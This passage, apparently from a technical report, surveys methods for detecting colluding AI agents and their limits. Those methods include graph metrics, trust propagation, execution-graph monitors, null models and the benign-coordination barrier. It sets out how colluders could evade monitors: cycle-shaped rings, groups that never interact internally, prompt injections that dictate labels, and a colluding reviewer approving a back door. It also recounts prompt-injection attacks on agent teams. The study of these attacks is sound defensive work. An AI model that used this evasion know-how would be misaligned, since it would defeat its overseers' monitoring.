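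Detectors of AI-generated text can fail even where the other accounts belong to people. The fox8 botnet was a network of over a thousand accounts involved in cryptocurrency scams. Models trained to detect AI-generated text missed it, according to a researcher who helped uncover it and described the case in Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026). The team found the accounts because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals to follow instructions. *When Detection Fails* (2025) criticizes tests that assume the defender knows which model wrote the text. An operator can cheaply fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of the desired style) and keep the result private.

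Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would, like bot scores, fail to find collusion on a platform for agents, because it would flag every honest post too. Grouping the flags by user, hour or topic wouldn't help, because every group would be entirely machine-written. An imperfect detector would score some agents higher than others, but the differences might reflect only each agent's model or writing style.

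Such a detector could still find people posing as agents. A tool that identified which model wrote a post would be more useful, because it would help an analyst choose the right baseline. The embeddings in the baseline table are poorly suited to this because two responses to different prompts get almost the same similarity score whether they come from one model or two.

### The same conclusion in different words

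Colluding agents may give different arguments for the same conclusion. One could praise a software library's speed, another its documentation and a third its license. Embeddings are not designed to isolate this shared stance, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity was only a modest predictor of whether two responses expressed the same idea.

An analyst can measure agreement directly by having people or a language model label the claims and stance in each post. The analyst then counts how often two agents agree on the topics they both discuss, and compares this with how often honest agents running on the same models agree.

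How strongly a shared metaphor suggests that two agents are connected depends on how often unconnected agents would share it. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to record what time was compared to in 750 metaphors from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses, so two responses drawn independently would both mention one about 65% of the time. A glacier appeared in 22 responses, or 2.9%, so two independent responses would both mention one less than once in 1,000 times. A shared glacier therefore looks like much better evidence of a connection. But if all 22 had come from the same model, which supplied 50 responses, two unconnected agents using that model would both mention a glacier about 19% of the time.

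Labels can be wrong or misleading when a post contains more than one claim. For example, 132 of the 750 responses offered a list of metaphors. The effective number of metaphors is the number of equally common metaphors that would give the same diversity. It was 6.2 when every metaphor was counted and 1.9 when only responses that committed to one were included. How the analyst treats lists can therefore change how surprising a match seems.

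The labels' level of detail also matters. If labels are as broad as "recommends a popular library", nearly every agent may get the same one. If they are as specific as "says the library halves build times on large projects", two colluders may get different labels for the same sales pitch.

Some posts fit no label. In a related test by Schaeffer and colleagues, the labeling model could not classify 20% of responses to a plain request for a metaphor. That share rose to between 39% and 45% under the strongest rewordings of the request, such as one that asked for startling imagery. An analyst can compare two posts only if both have labels. If labeling failures are independent across posts, the analyst can compare 64% of pairs under the plain request but only 30% to 37% under the strongest rewordings. An operator could get the same effect by asking its agents for unusual writing.

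Stance is also easy to misread. An agent may quote a claim to rebut it, or pretend to hold the opposite view. In the Taiwan campaign that Republic World describes, some accounts appeared to support the ruling party but amplified Beijing-aligned messages by interacting with pro-China accounts. A system that labeled only their own posts would misclassify their stance. If a language model assigns the labels, an agent could also include a prompt injection in its post to dictate the label.

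Even accurate labels would not separate colluders from agents they have persuaded. In two of the TeleTwin simulations, honest agents could read a paraphrased campaign's posts, and in each run 15 of them restated its story in their own words. None did when the campaign's posts were hidden from them. The embedding detector flagged 11 of the 15 (73%) in each run, compared with about half of the other honest channels. The gap is uncertain with so few channels, but it is what one would expect from a content measure, since these agents were repeating the campaign's message.

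## Unusual patterns of interaction

A colluding agent can reword and delay its posts, but it still has to address other agents, and a public forum usually shows who replied to whom. An analyst can draw these interactions as a directed graph, with a link from each agent to every agent it has replied to, upvoted or followed. These links differ from those in a coordination network, which connect accounts that behave alike.

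### Measuring a ring

Suppose agents A, B, C and D secretly endorse each other, each commenting on the posts of the other three. A also comments on a post by E, an honest agent. Three more honest agents, F, G and H, comment on E's posts, and G comments on one of F's.

Four measures describe the resulting graph. Density is the share of possible links that exist, m / [n(n − 1)] for *m* links among *n* agents. Reciprocity is the share of links that the other agent returns:

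r = Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ / Σ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* has a link to agent *j* and 0 otherwise. Clustering shows how often two neighbors of the same agent are neighbors themselves. Ignoring the direction of links, it is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples (an agent and two of its neighbors). Betweenness counts the pairs of other agents whose shortest path runs through a given agent. If a pair has several equally short paths, the agent gets credit for its share of them.

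| Measure | A, B, C and D | E, F, G and H |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 12/12 = 1 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Reciprocity | 1 | 0 |
| Clustering | 1 | 0.6 |
| Highest betweenness in the whole graph | 12 (A) | 14 (E) |

The ring stands out on the first three measures. A has high betweenness because it is the ring's only connection to the other agents, but E scores higher simply because it is popular.

The ring can also easily avoid detection by the first three measures. If A endorses only B, B only C, C only D, and D only A, density falls to 0.33 and both reciprocity and clustering fall to zero. Each member then receives one endorsement instead of three.

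### What would stand out on Moltbook

Mutual links are rare on Moltbook, so a ring of coordinated agents could stand out there. Li linked each agent to the agents whose posts it commented on, and found 68,207 links among 22,620 agents, a density of 0.000133. Only 371 pairs had commented on each other's posts, a reciprocity of 1.09%, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human social networks. A ring of ten agents that all commented on each other's posts would add 45 mutual pairs, or 11% of the new total.

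Other measurements of reciprocity are higher. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang and colleagues) reports 4.1%, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports 19.7%. Different definitions of a link explain some of the gap. Li counts only comments on another agent's post, while the other two also count replies to comments, so an author who answers a commenter creates a mutual link. Mass commenting also lowers reciprocity, since an account that comments on 5,000 agents and gets no answers adds 5,000 one-way links.

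The choice of figure affects how suspicious a ring looks. In Li's network, an agent has 0.03 mutual partners on average. In the *Anatomy* network, agents reply to 11.7 others on average, so at a reciprocity of 19.7% they have about 2.3 mutual partners. Nine mutual partners would still be unusual, but an honest agent that replies to many others could have that many.

Clustering is a weaker clue. The *Anatomy* network has a clustering of 0.043 by the formula above, but averaging the clustering of each agent gives 0.470. Hubs dominate the first figure because an agent with 5,000 neighbors is the center of about 12.5 million connected triples, whereas one with five neighbors is the center of ten. The second figure better reflects an ordinary agent's neighborhood, and it shows that tight neighborhoods are common.

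*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares Moltbook's agent network with randomly rewired versions in which every agent kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. Clustering was higher in the real network, but Hou and Ji also report fewer triangles there. These results are hard to reconcile because rewiring barely changes the number of connected triples. The triangles were counted in a random sample of 5,000 agents, which may have contained unusually few links.

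High betweenness mostly identifies hubs. Hou and Ji found that the top 10% of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions. In the coordination graph that Mukherjee and colleagues built, the top 1% hold 46% of the betweenness. A colluding group that replies mainly to hubs is doing what most agents do. A ring whose members upvote each other but never comment would not appear in any of the reply networks.

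### Spreading trust from known honest accounts

Research on fake accounts offers a way to analyze the whole graph at once. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) defines Sybil accounts as fake identities that one malicious user creates to gain unfair power or resources. *Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, which looks for these accounts by spreading trust through the graph from accounts that the platform knows to be honest.

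The platform divides a fixed amount of trust among these accounts. At each step, every account splits its trust equally among its neighbors:

Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u)

Here Tᵢ(v) is account *v*'s trust after step *i*, the sum is over *v*'s neighbors *u*, and deg(u) is *u*'s number of links. The links have no direction because they are mutual friendships. After about log *n* steps for *n* accounts, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result. The accounts with the lowest scores are the most suspect.

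Suppose F in the example above starts with 100 units of trust, every link counts as a friendship, and the process runs for log₂ 8 = 3 steps. The middle column of the next table gives the resulting scores. The last column gives the scores recalculated after B, C and D each add one link to an honest agent (F, G and H respectively).

| Agent | Score with one link between the groups | Score with four links |
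|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| D | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| E | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| F (trusted at the start) | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| G | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| H | 6.3 | 2.4 |

With one link between the groups, every honest agent scores at least 6.3 and every colluder at most 1.6. Dividing by the number of links matters because, as *SybilBelief* (2013) notes, spreading trust this way favors well-connected accounts. A and H hold equal trust after three steps, but A has four links and H has one.

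Stopping the process early also matters, because after a few steps little trust has crossed the single link to the ring. If the process continued indefinitely, trust would spread in proportion to each account's links, and all eight agents would score 4.5.

This works only if fake accounts have few links to honest ones. Blogthinkbig's *Social networking holds the key to preventing dangerous Sybil attacks* (2014) explains that creating accounts is easy to automate, but a social connection implies trust, which takes effort to build. With three more links between fake and honest accounts, as in the last column of the table, B ties with E, while F, the one agent known to be honest, comes last.

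On Tuenti, a Spanish social network, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most likely to be fake deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after user reports. The 90% figure is the precision within that group and does not show how many fake accounts were outside it.

*The Art of Social Bots* (2019) later concluded that the assumption fails on real social networks, and *Íntegro* (2017) points out that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social engineering. Íntegro therefore tries to predict which real users are likely to accept fake friends, and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro's precision on Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. Since precision can't exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been around 10% or lower in at least part of that comparison.

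The assumption is even weaker for agents. A friendship requires the other person to accept it, but an agent can reply to almost anyone without permission. The three links that defeated SybilRank in the example could be three unsolicited comments.

An analyst could instead let trust flow only from an honest agent to the agents it chooses to answer. But honest agents on Moltbook answer whatever the feed shows them. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.8% came through mentions. A comment from an honest agent is therefore poor evidence that the recipient is honest. Counting only mutual links would be stricter, but the 371 mutual pairs in Li's network include at most 742 agents, so at least 97% of the population could not receive any trust.

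New accounts are another problem. *Friend or Faux* (2020) notes that tests of these methods often required accounts to be at least one to six months old, so that they had time to form links. That rule would exclude every agent in a nine-day archive of a newly launched forum. Trust propagation might work better on links that require an agent to give something up, such as payments or access to a private memory.

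### Graph neural networks

Trust propagation uses a fixed rule. A graph neural network learns its rule from accounts that someone has already labeled as colluding or honest. Its inputs are the graph and a list of numbers for each account, such as its age, its posting rate and the embeddings of its posts. The network then updates these numbers in rounds of message passing, in which each account's new numbers depend on its own and its neighbors':

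h′ᵥ = f(W₁hᵥ + W₂ × average of hᵤ over the neighbors *u* of *v*)

Here hᵥ is the list of numbers for account *v*, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that the network learns, and *f* is a simple nonlinear function. After two rounds, an account's numbers also reflect its neighbors' neighbors. A final layer turns these numbers into a probability that the account is colluding, and training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels.

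The effect appears in a simplified version where each agent in the ring example starts with one number, the share of its links that are mutual. One round averages that number with its neighbors' average. B goes from 1 to 0.96, A stays at 0.75, and F, G and H stay at zero. E rises from zero to 0.09 because A commented on its post. So an honest agent that colluders target heavily can start to resemble them. Hubs add to the problem, because any two agents that received comments from the same mass commenter are only two links apart.

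The network can learn only what its labels record, which in *MoltGraph* is spam rather than collusion.

Holding out single accounts for testing also makes the task too easy, as it did for the Behavior Change model. A fair test holds out whole groups, later weeks and entire communities. Zhang and colleagues found that half of the submolts with any posts had a lifespan of 1.8 hours or less, so a detector on Moltbook would constantly encounter new communities. It could also encounter a group whose operator had copied the link pattern of ordinary accounts.

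### Execution graphs in multi-agent systems

The operator of a team of agents can record much more than an outsider can. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each run of such a team as an execution graph, whose nodes are agents and tools and whose links are messages and tool calls. A monitoring agent, also called SentinelAgent, compares the graph with the team's permitted roles and connections. It uses other models to check individual steps for prompt injections and compares sequences of steps with a library of known attack paths. If a sequence looks suspicious but no step in it does, a human reviews it.

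The paper claims this can detect collusion, but neither of its two case studies includes colluding agents. The first is an email assistant made up of a classifier, a summarizer and a responder. In one attack, an incoming email asks the assistant to forward a malicious link, and the responder forwards it. In another, a stranger asks what the user is doing, and the responder reveals the user's dinner plans.

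The second case study uses Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent team. A text file contains the claim that it can only be read by running it as a program, along with an invented conversation in which the user approves. The agents run the program, which uploads a private file to the attacker's server.

In each case, one outsider's text misleads agents that have no hidden plan. The paper reports that SentinelAgent caught the attacks, but it gives no recall or false-alarm rate. The email example also shows a limit of checking structure alone. The forwarding attack follows the normal path for an automatic reply, from the email listener to the classifier, the responder and then the email sender, so the monitor had to rely on the content of the steps.

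Colluding agents could also follow the normal path. If a coding agent adds a back door and a colluding reviewer approves the code, the graph contains the same submission and approval as it would for an honest review.

Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) provide the error measurements that the case studies lack, though for a different problem. In *MAADBench*, they had teams of agents solve simulated escape rooms with a known correct answer for every step, and labeled each failed step an anomaly. They then tested 25 detectors on 17,180 steps, about 20% of which were anomalies.

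| What the detector learned from | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No training examples | Gemma, a language model | 0.60 |
| Normal steps only | DOMINANT, a graph method | 0.70 |
| 5% of the anomalies labeled | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| Full labels | XGBoost | 0.88 |

Graph methods did not always detect well. TAM, another graph method that learned from normal steps, scored 0.42, worse than chance. XGBoost, the best detector overall, used features such as token counts and embeddings rather than a graph. G-Safeguard, which models interactions between agents, scored 0.83 with the same labels as XGBoost.

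These scores are for detecting failures such as wrong calculations and bad tool calls. Colluding agents might complete every step correctly, so the scores do not estimate how well the detectors would find them. When one failure led to others, detectors were slightly worse at finding the first failure than at finding similar isolated ones, while most were better at finding failures in the middle of the chain. This pattern may carry over to detectors of steering, which could flag the agents that a group has influenced and miss the group.

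In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report much better results without using any labeled anomalies. Skynet uses message passing to summarize each run, groups 4,494 normal runs into 150 typical patterns, and flags any new run that is far from all of them. It caught 89.4% of 808 attacks and failures and falsely flagged five of 562 normal runs (0.89%).

Skynet was tested on normal runs and anomalies from different datasets, so it could score well partly by recognizing differences in tasks or record-keeping. In MAADBench, normal and failed steps came from the same teams doing the same tasks, and the best detector trained only on normal steps reached 0.70. Skynet's recall was also lower on indirect prompt injections, whose runs closely resembled normal ones. Colluding agents that do their assigned jobs would probably be even harder to detect.

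### Groups that never interact internally

A coordinated group can influence outsiders without its members interacting in public. An operator can instruct each agent privately and have it address only honest agents. The group then has an internal density of zero, with no mutual links or triangles between members.

On Moltbook, that absence would not be suspicious either. At the density in Li's network, 20 agents chosen at random would have an average of 0.05 links among them (20 × 19 × 0.000133), and about 95% of such samples would have none.

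What remains is a set of agents that address the same outsiders. An analyst can connect two agents when they have replied to the same accounts, then ask whether they share more targets than chance allows. In a network of *m* links rewired at random in the way that Hou and Ji describe, the expected number of shared targets for agents *i* and *j* is approximately

kᵢkⱼ × Σ kᵥ² / m²

where kᵢ and kⱼ are the numbers of agents they address and kᵥ is the number of agents that address target *v*.

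Hubs, which are agents that many others address, greatly increase the number of targets that two agents share by chance. Suppose that 1,000 agents receive 10,000 links and two agents address ten targets each. If every target is equally popular, the two share an average of 0.1 targets. If ten hubs receive half the links, the average rises to 2.5. Shared hubs are weak evidence of coordination, as are shared popular posts. Even two agents that share several obscure targets may be honest, because agents that wake at the same time see the same new posts.

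The overlap among the four mass commenters that Li identified could be unusually high or unusually low, depending on the baseline. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts. The busiest two wrote 46,074 and 40,219 comments. If each had put every comment on a different post, chosen at random from the 91,792 in the data, those two alone would have shared about 20,000 posts, and 877 would suggest that the operator had divided the posts between the accounts. If each of the four had instead commented repeatedly on just 2,000 random posts, chance would produce about 250 shared posts, and 877 would suggest that the accounts had targeted the same posts.

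Li also found that 97% to 99% of the posts these accounts targeted had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for ordinary comments. This could reflect a shared preference for obscure posts or how quickly the accounts comment, since a 12-minute-old post has had little time to collect upvotes.

The target may also be something other than an agent. In the largest operation that Zhang and colleagues found, 136 agents made 2,411 posts containing the same command to create a cryptocurrency token. The repeated text was enough to identify the operation, and the agents did not need to reply to each other. The researchers attribute such patterns to groups of accounts with the same owner, but independent agents that wanted the token would also have had to post a command in the required format.

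A careful operator can also avoid shared targets. Twenty colluding agents can reach 200 outsiders without overlap if each approaches ten. But each outsider then receives the message from only one member, so the group loses the appearance of independent agreement, which is often the reason for running several accounts.

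## Telling collusion from innocent similarity

Timing, wording and interaction patterns all measure how alike agents are. As in the test for committed agents, a likelihood ratio determines how much a match should count:

odds of collusion after a match = odds before × P(match if colluding) / P(match if honest)

A match between agents provides almost no evidence of collusion if honest agents match almost as often as colluders do. The hardest part is estimating how often honest agents match, because that depends on everything else they have in common.

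### Matches that chance produces

Agents with nothing in common still match by accident, and a large population gives them many opportunities. Suppose that 10,000 agents each upvote any one of 1,000 posts with probability 2%, independently of each other, so that each casts about 20 votes. Two agents then share 1,000 × 0.02², or 0.4, upvotes on average. The Poisson approximation, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the probability that a pair shares at least five:

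1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4²/2! + 0.4³/3! + 0.4⁴/4!) ≈ 0.00006

Because 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs, about 3,000 pairs would share five or more upvotes by chance, though any one of them might look very suspicious to an analyst. If every agent cast exactly 20 votes, the number would fall to about 1,200. The extra matches come from agents that vote more than average.

Raising the cutoff to eight shared upvotes brings the expected number of accidental pairs below one, but it also misses colluders that share only five, six or seven.

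A very active account can repost a coordinated group significantly more often than chance predicts even if few of its reposts go to that group, and correcting for the number of accounts tested doesn't solve this problem. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), which examines Chinese-language coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X, looks for outside accounts that amplify them. About 1.83% of outside accounts' reposts went to the coordinated accounts, so the paper tests whether each account's share is higher than that, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected proportion of false positives among the accounts it flags. An account with 10,000 reposts would be expected to send 183 of them to the coordinated group by chance. If it sent 230, the excess would be 3.5 standard deviations, but only 2.3% of its reposts would have gone to the group. The paper therefore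 also requires at least half of an account's reposts to go to the group.

### When colluders are rare

Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 agents collude, and that a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 45 colluders and about 100 of the 9,950 honest agents, so only about 31% of the flagged agents collude. The odds formula gives the same answer, since multiplying the initial odds of 50 to 9,950 by 0.9/0.01, or 90, gives about 0.45 to 1. For 90% of the flagged agents to be colluders at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

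With error rates like these, a flag can justify a closer look but not a ban. Magelinski and colleagues want people to review what coordination detectors flag, and they want platforms to let users appeal. They also warn that governments could use the detectors to find and disrupt protest organizers. Their safeguard is to look only for tightly synchronized actions, since grassroots organizers seldom automate their messages. This would not protect honest AI agents, which are all automated and often share a schedule.

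### Innocent causes and how to allow for them

When honest agents behave alike, it is mostly for reasons other than chance. A null model can account for a known reason by holding it fixed and randomizing the rest.

| Innocent cause | What honest agents come to share | What the null model holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Wording, judgments of posts | The model behind each action |
| Same prompt template | Format, order of tool calls | The software's public template |
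| Same schedule | Busy hours, bursts of activity | Each agent's wake-ups or hourly activity |
| Same news | Topics, links, sudden attention to a post | The topic and hour of each action |
| Same ranking algorithm | Votes and replies on the top posts | The posts that each agent was shown |
| Emergent convention | Names, labels, habits | What each agent had seen others do |

The ranking algorithm alone can make innocent agents look coordinated in the calculation above. If the feed shows every agent the same 50 posts and each agent upvotes 20 of them at random, two agents share 20²/50, or eight, upvotes on average instead of 0.4. The cutoff of eight would then flag more than half of all pairs. Only the platform's operator is likely to know which posts each agent was shown.

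An analyst can allow for several causes at once by shuffling actions within blocks. The analyst first sorts the upvotes into blocks with the same model, hour and topic. Within each block, a program then reassigns the upvoted posts at random among the votes. Every agent keeps its number of votes in the block and every post keeps its number of upvotes, but any special connection between two agents disappears. The program repeats this many times and computes

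p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of shuffles and β is the number in which the pair was at least as similar as in the real data.

An example shows what the blocks do. In one hour, agents cast 100 upvotes on posts about databases, half from agents on model X and half from agents on model Y. One post receives 40 of model X's votes and five of model Y's. Agents A and B both run on model X, cast one vote each, and both choose that post. If the program shuffles all 100 votes together, A and B both get the post with probability (45/100) × (44/99), or 0.20. If it shuffles only model X's votes, the probability is (40/50) × (39/49), or 0.64. If the same thing happens in six separate hours, the probability of all six matches is about 1 in 16,000 when all votes are shuffled together and 1 in 15 when only model X's votes are shuffled.

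Narrower blocks filter out more innocent similarity, but they can also hide collusion. If A and B were the only agents on model X to vote in an hour, and both chose the same post, every shuffle would return the same result and the p-value would be 1. As with similar wording, a large colluding group would also distort the baseline it is compared against, unless the analyst builds that baseline from fresh copies of the model.

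### What null models do to known campaigns

In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues suggested shuffling accounts' actions but left it for future work. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, built a version that allows for how active each account is and how popular each item is. In their data on a Cuban influence campaign, two pairs of accounts had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 in their hashtag use. A fixed similarity threshold would flag both pairs or neither, but under the null model the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01 and the more active pair had one above 0.9. The typical similarity between two accounts under the model rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to more than 0.9 when each has used 500, so 0.74 was lower than expected for the more active pair.

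The best version scored an account by multiplying its p-values across hashtags, links and retweets, and then across all the accounts it shared items with. Its AUROC averaged about 0.75 on nine campaigns, ranging from 1.00 on a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 on an Iranian one, where the comparison accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign's accounts. Silva and colleagues note that their null model ignores timing, topics and communities, so people with a common interest can look coordinated.

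What a null model holds fixed can matter more than the choice of detector. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) compared four null models for timing on 26 known campaigns. Each keeps the record of which account acted on which item and randomizes only the times. They then estimated, for each type of action in each campaign, whether the remaining signal was strong enough for a fast algorithm to detect a group of that size.

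| What the null model preserves about timing | Share of cases where detection should be easy |
|---|---|
| The period in which anyone performed that type of action | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% |
| Each account's active days and usual hours | 54% |
| When accounts in general acted on each item | 36% |

The first two null models left a strong signal for the campaigns but also made many ordinary accounts look synchronized. The last model explained the ordinary accounts better, but in half of the cases it also explained away the campaign. Part of the reason was that many blocks were very small. Many items had only two users, so randomizing the times among those users changed nothing.

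A simple null model that preserves only each account's active period recovered the campaign accounts best. Iannucci and colleagues take this as a sign that the accounts in the datasets were not hiding among ordinary patterns of timing, perhaps because platforms mostly catch accounts that don't hide. Among scheduled agents, this model would flag any agents that share a timer.

The same work gives a rough idea of how alike the members of a small group must be. Each pair gets a score of −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. Let μ be the average score among the *k* members of a group hidden in a population of *n*. For a small group, the fast algorithm works when

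μ > √n / (k − 1)

For 50 colluders among 10,000 agents, μ has to exceed 2.04, which corresponds to a geometric mean p-value of about 0.05 across the group's 1,225 pairs. For ten colluders, the geometric mean has to be about 0.000006.

No method is reliable below a level of approximately √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)), either. With 50 colluders, this is 0.47, or a typical p-value of 0.23. Below that level, any test's false-positive rate and miss rate add up to at least 34%. From about 0.66, checking every possible group of 50 would reveal the colluders in theory, but there are far too many groups to check in practice.

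Combining *M* independent types of action would divide these thresholds by √M. The gain was smaller on the real campaigns, because a typical pair had acted on the same items in only one or two of the seven types, and different members took part in different types. The formulas also assume that pairs are independent once the null model has accounted for common causes. For agents, a common cause missing from the model would break that assumption and make a group of honest agents stand out.

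### Agents that share only a goal

A shared goal is harder to control for than a shared model or schedule, because colluders have one by definition and honest agents may have the same one. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much coordination a shared goal produces before any planning.

Researchers simulated a social network of 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a specific hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed. At each of 50 steps, an agent saw up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others. It could then post, comment, re-share or follow.

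The researchers varied what the campaign agents knew about their team and ran each setting three times. In the first setting, the agents had the same goal but did not know who their teammates were. In the second, the prompt named their teammates. In the third, the agents also met in a private channel every five steps to review their results and propose strategies. A separate agent merged these proposals into a ranked list of five strategies.

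| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% | – |
| Density of links within the group | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Reciprocity within the group | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in re-shared posts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
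| Positivity of comments | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.62–0.64 |

An agent that chose authors at random would send 18% (9/49) of its re-shares to teammates. Agents given only a shared goal sent 82%. Their posts were also far more alike than those of ordinary agents on the same model, and telling them who their teammates were raised that similarity by only 0.01. So campaign agents show the usual signals of coordination mostly because they share a goal.

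The positivity of comments is an exception. Campaign agents given only a goal were slightly more positive toward each other than ordinary agents were, and the gap more than doubled when they knew who their teammates were. Unusual friendliness might therefore be a better sign than similar posts that agents know they are allied, though one simulation is weak evidence.

Teamwork also changed the campaign's reach more than its wording. Ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times in the first setting and 1.19 times with joint planning, a 59% increase, while the similarity of the posts rose by 0.02. A detector based on wording would barely distinguish the planned campaign from the looser, less effective one.

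The hashtag limits what we can learn from the experiment about agents that don't know each other. At the start, only the campaign agents knew it, so any early post containing it identified its author as a teammate. An agent instructed to spread the hashtag had an obvious reason to re-share such a post. Agents with a vaguer goal, such as improving a company's reputation, would have a harder time finding each other.

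The experiment also doesn't separate colluding agents from honest agents with the same goal. If one operator secretly ran the ten agents, even the first setting would be collusion, because readers would mistake them for independent supporters. But if ten unconnected owners each asked an agent to promote the candidate, the record might look much the same. The ordinary agents don't substitute for this independent group, because nobody asked them to promote anything, and the paper doesn't report similarity separately for those that agreed with the campaign.

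Orlando and colleagues conclude that just revealing who is on the team produces nearly as much coordination as joint planning. But according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also added explicit instructions for coordination, so some of the increase may come from those instructions. The small scale is also a problem, because ten agents have only 90 possible directed links among them, and a density of 0.89 leaves little room for planning to add more. Three runs per setting also give only a rough idea of the variation.

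The campaign agents were not told to hide and had no detector to avoid, so their scores reflect a group that was not trying to match the distribution of honest behavior.

### The benign-coordination barrier

If honest groups can look coordinated, a detector has to let even the most coordinated-looking ones pass. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, calls the resulting limit on detection the benign-coordination barrier. The paper is about a different kind of hidden group, in which one attacker uses many accounts to question an AI model and trains a smaller model on the answers. The provider has to find the group from the questions alone.

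Suppose that a detector gives each group of accounts *G* a score ψ(G) and raises an alarm when the highest score of the week exceeds a threshold. For a population of *A* accounts and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the barrier is

B_α(A) = the smallest τ for which P(highest ψ(G) among innocent groups ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α

The detector catches a campaign exactly when its score ψ_c exceeds the barrier B_α(A). With α at 1%, the most distinctive innocent group exceeds the barrier in only one week in 100. Khilar admits that this condition nearly restates the definition of a threshold. The barrier is still useful in practice because a provider can measure it from innocent traffic, without an example of a campaign.

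A related result limits how often a test can catch a campaign that behaves exactly like some innocent group. If such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks, independently of everything else, a test with false-alarm rate α can catch the campaign at most α/π of the time. For instance, if the innocent group appears in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the test can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. A better algorithm can't exceed this limit without another kind of evidence.

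Khilar tested the idea on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each internet address as an account. In most tests, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 questions a week, with each account about as active as a typical user. An alarm counted as a detection only if it occurred with the campaign in the data and not without it.

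On the 24 weeks used for development, a detector called the two-scale test caught 93% of campaigns that used a set of math problems, 62% of those that used programming problems, and 1% of those that used a broad mix of instructions. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of any campaign. Khilar then fixed the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks. The next table also includes hollowed selection, a method that picks out accounts whose questions depart from normal traffic in the same direction, even slightly.

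| Activity added to the data | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign with math problems | 86% | 100% |
| Same campaign, half ordinary questions | 0% | 57% |
| Campaign with random questions from real users | 0% | 0% |
| Innocent test of the model's math, ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Innocent test of the model's math, three accounts | 88% | 34% |
| False alarms with nothing added | 1.8% | 1.9% |

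The fourth row is the strongest reason not to act on alarms automatically. A customer who checks a model's math skills from ten accounts sets off the detectors as often as an attacker does. Khilar concludes that the detectors find groups that concentrate on an unusual topic, whatever their reason.

Iannucci and colleagues found a similar barrier in their study of 26 Twitter campaigns. When they combined all types of action and searched for the most coordinated group, campaign accounts typically made up between 4% and 22% of it, depending on the null model. These groups of mostly ordinary accounts had a signal 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as that of the campaigns. Nearly every dataset contained a group denser than expected by chance, so finding one was not the difficulty.

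### Setting the threshold from whole weeks

The barrier also exposes a weakness in shuffling. A shuffle removes every connection between agents that the blocks do not preserve, including innocent ones that the analyst hasn't thought of. For example, a team of agents that shares a task would look suspicious even if the analyst had carefully matched models and hours. Khilar therefore never shuffles accounts or questions to set a threshold. Instead, the detector scores whole past weeks, with all their innocent groups intact, and uses a high percentile of those scores as the threshold.

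For agents, the two approaches can be combined. Block shuffling reduces similarity from known causes, and data from whole past weeks then shows how high innocent groups still score.

Past weeks are useful for setting a threshold only if they resemble the present and contain no campaign. Thresholds from early weeks produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. A measure of how strongly innocent accounts moved together rose from 1.14 times the shuffled level to 2.22 times between the two periods of the WildChat data. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks that set the threshold, hollowed selection caught it 32% of the time instead of 98%. A newly launched agent forum has no earlier period, and colluders may have been there from the first day.

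### What carries over to steering

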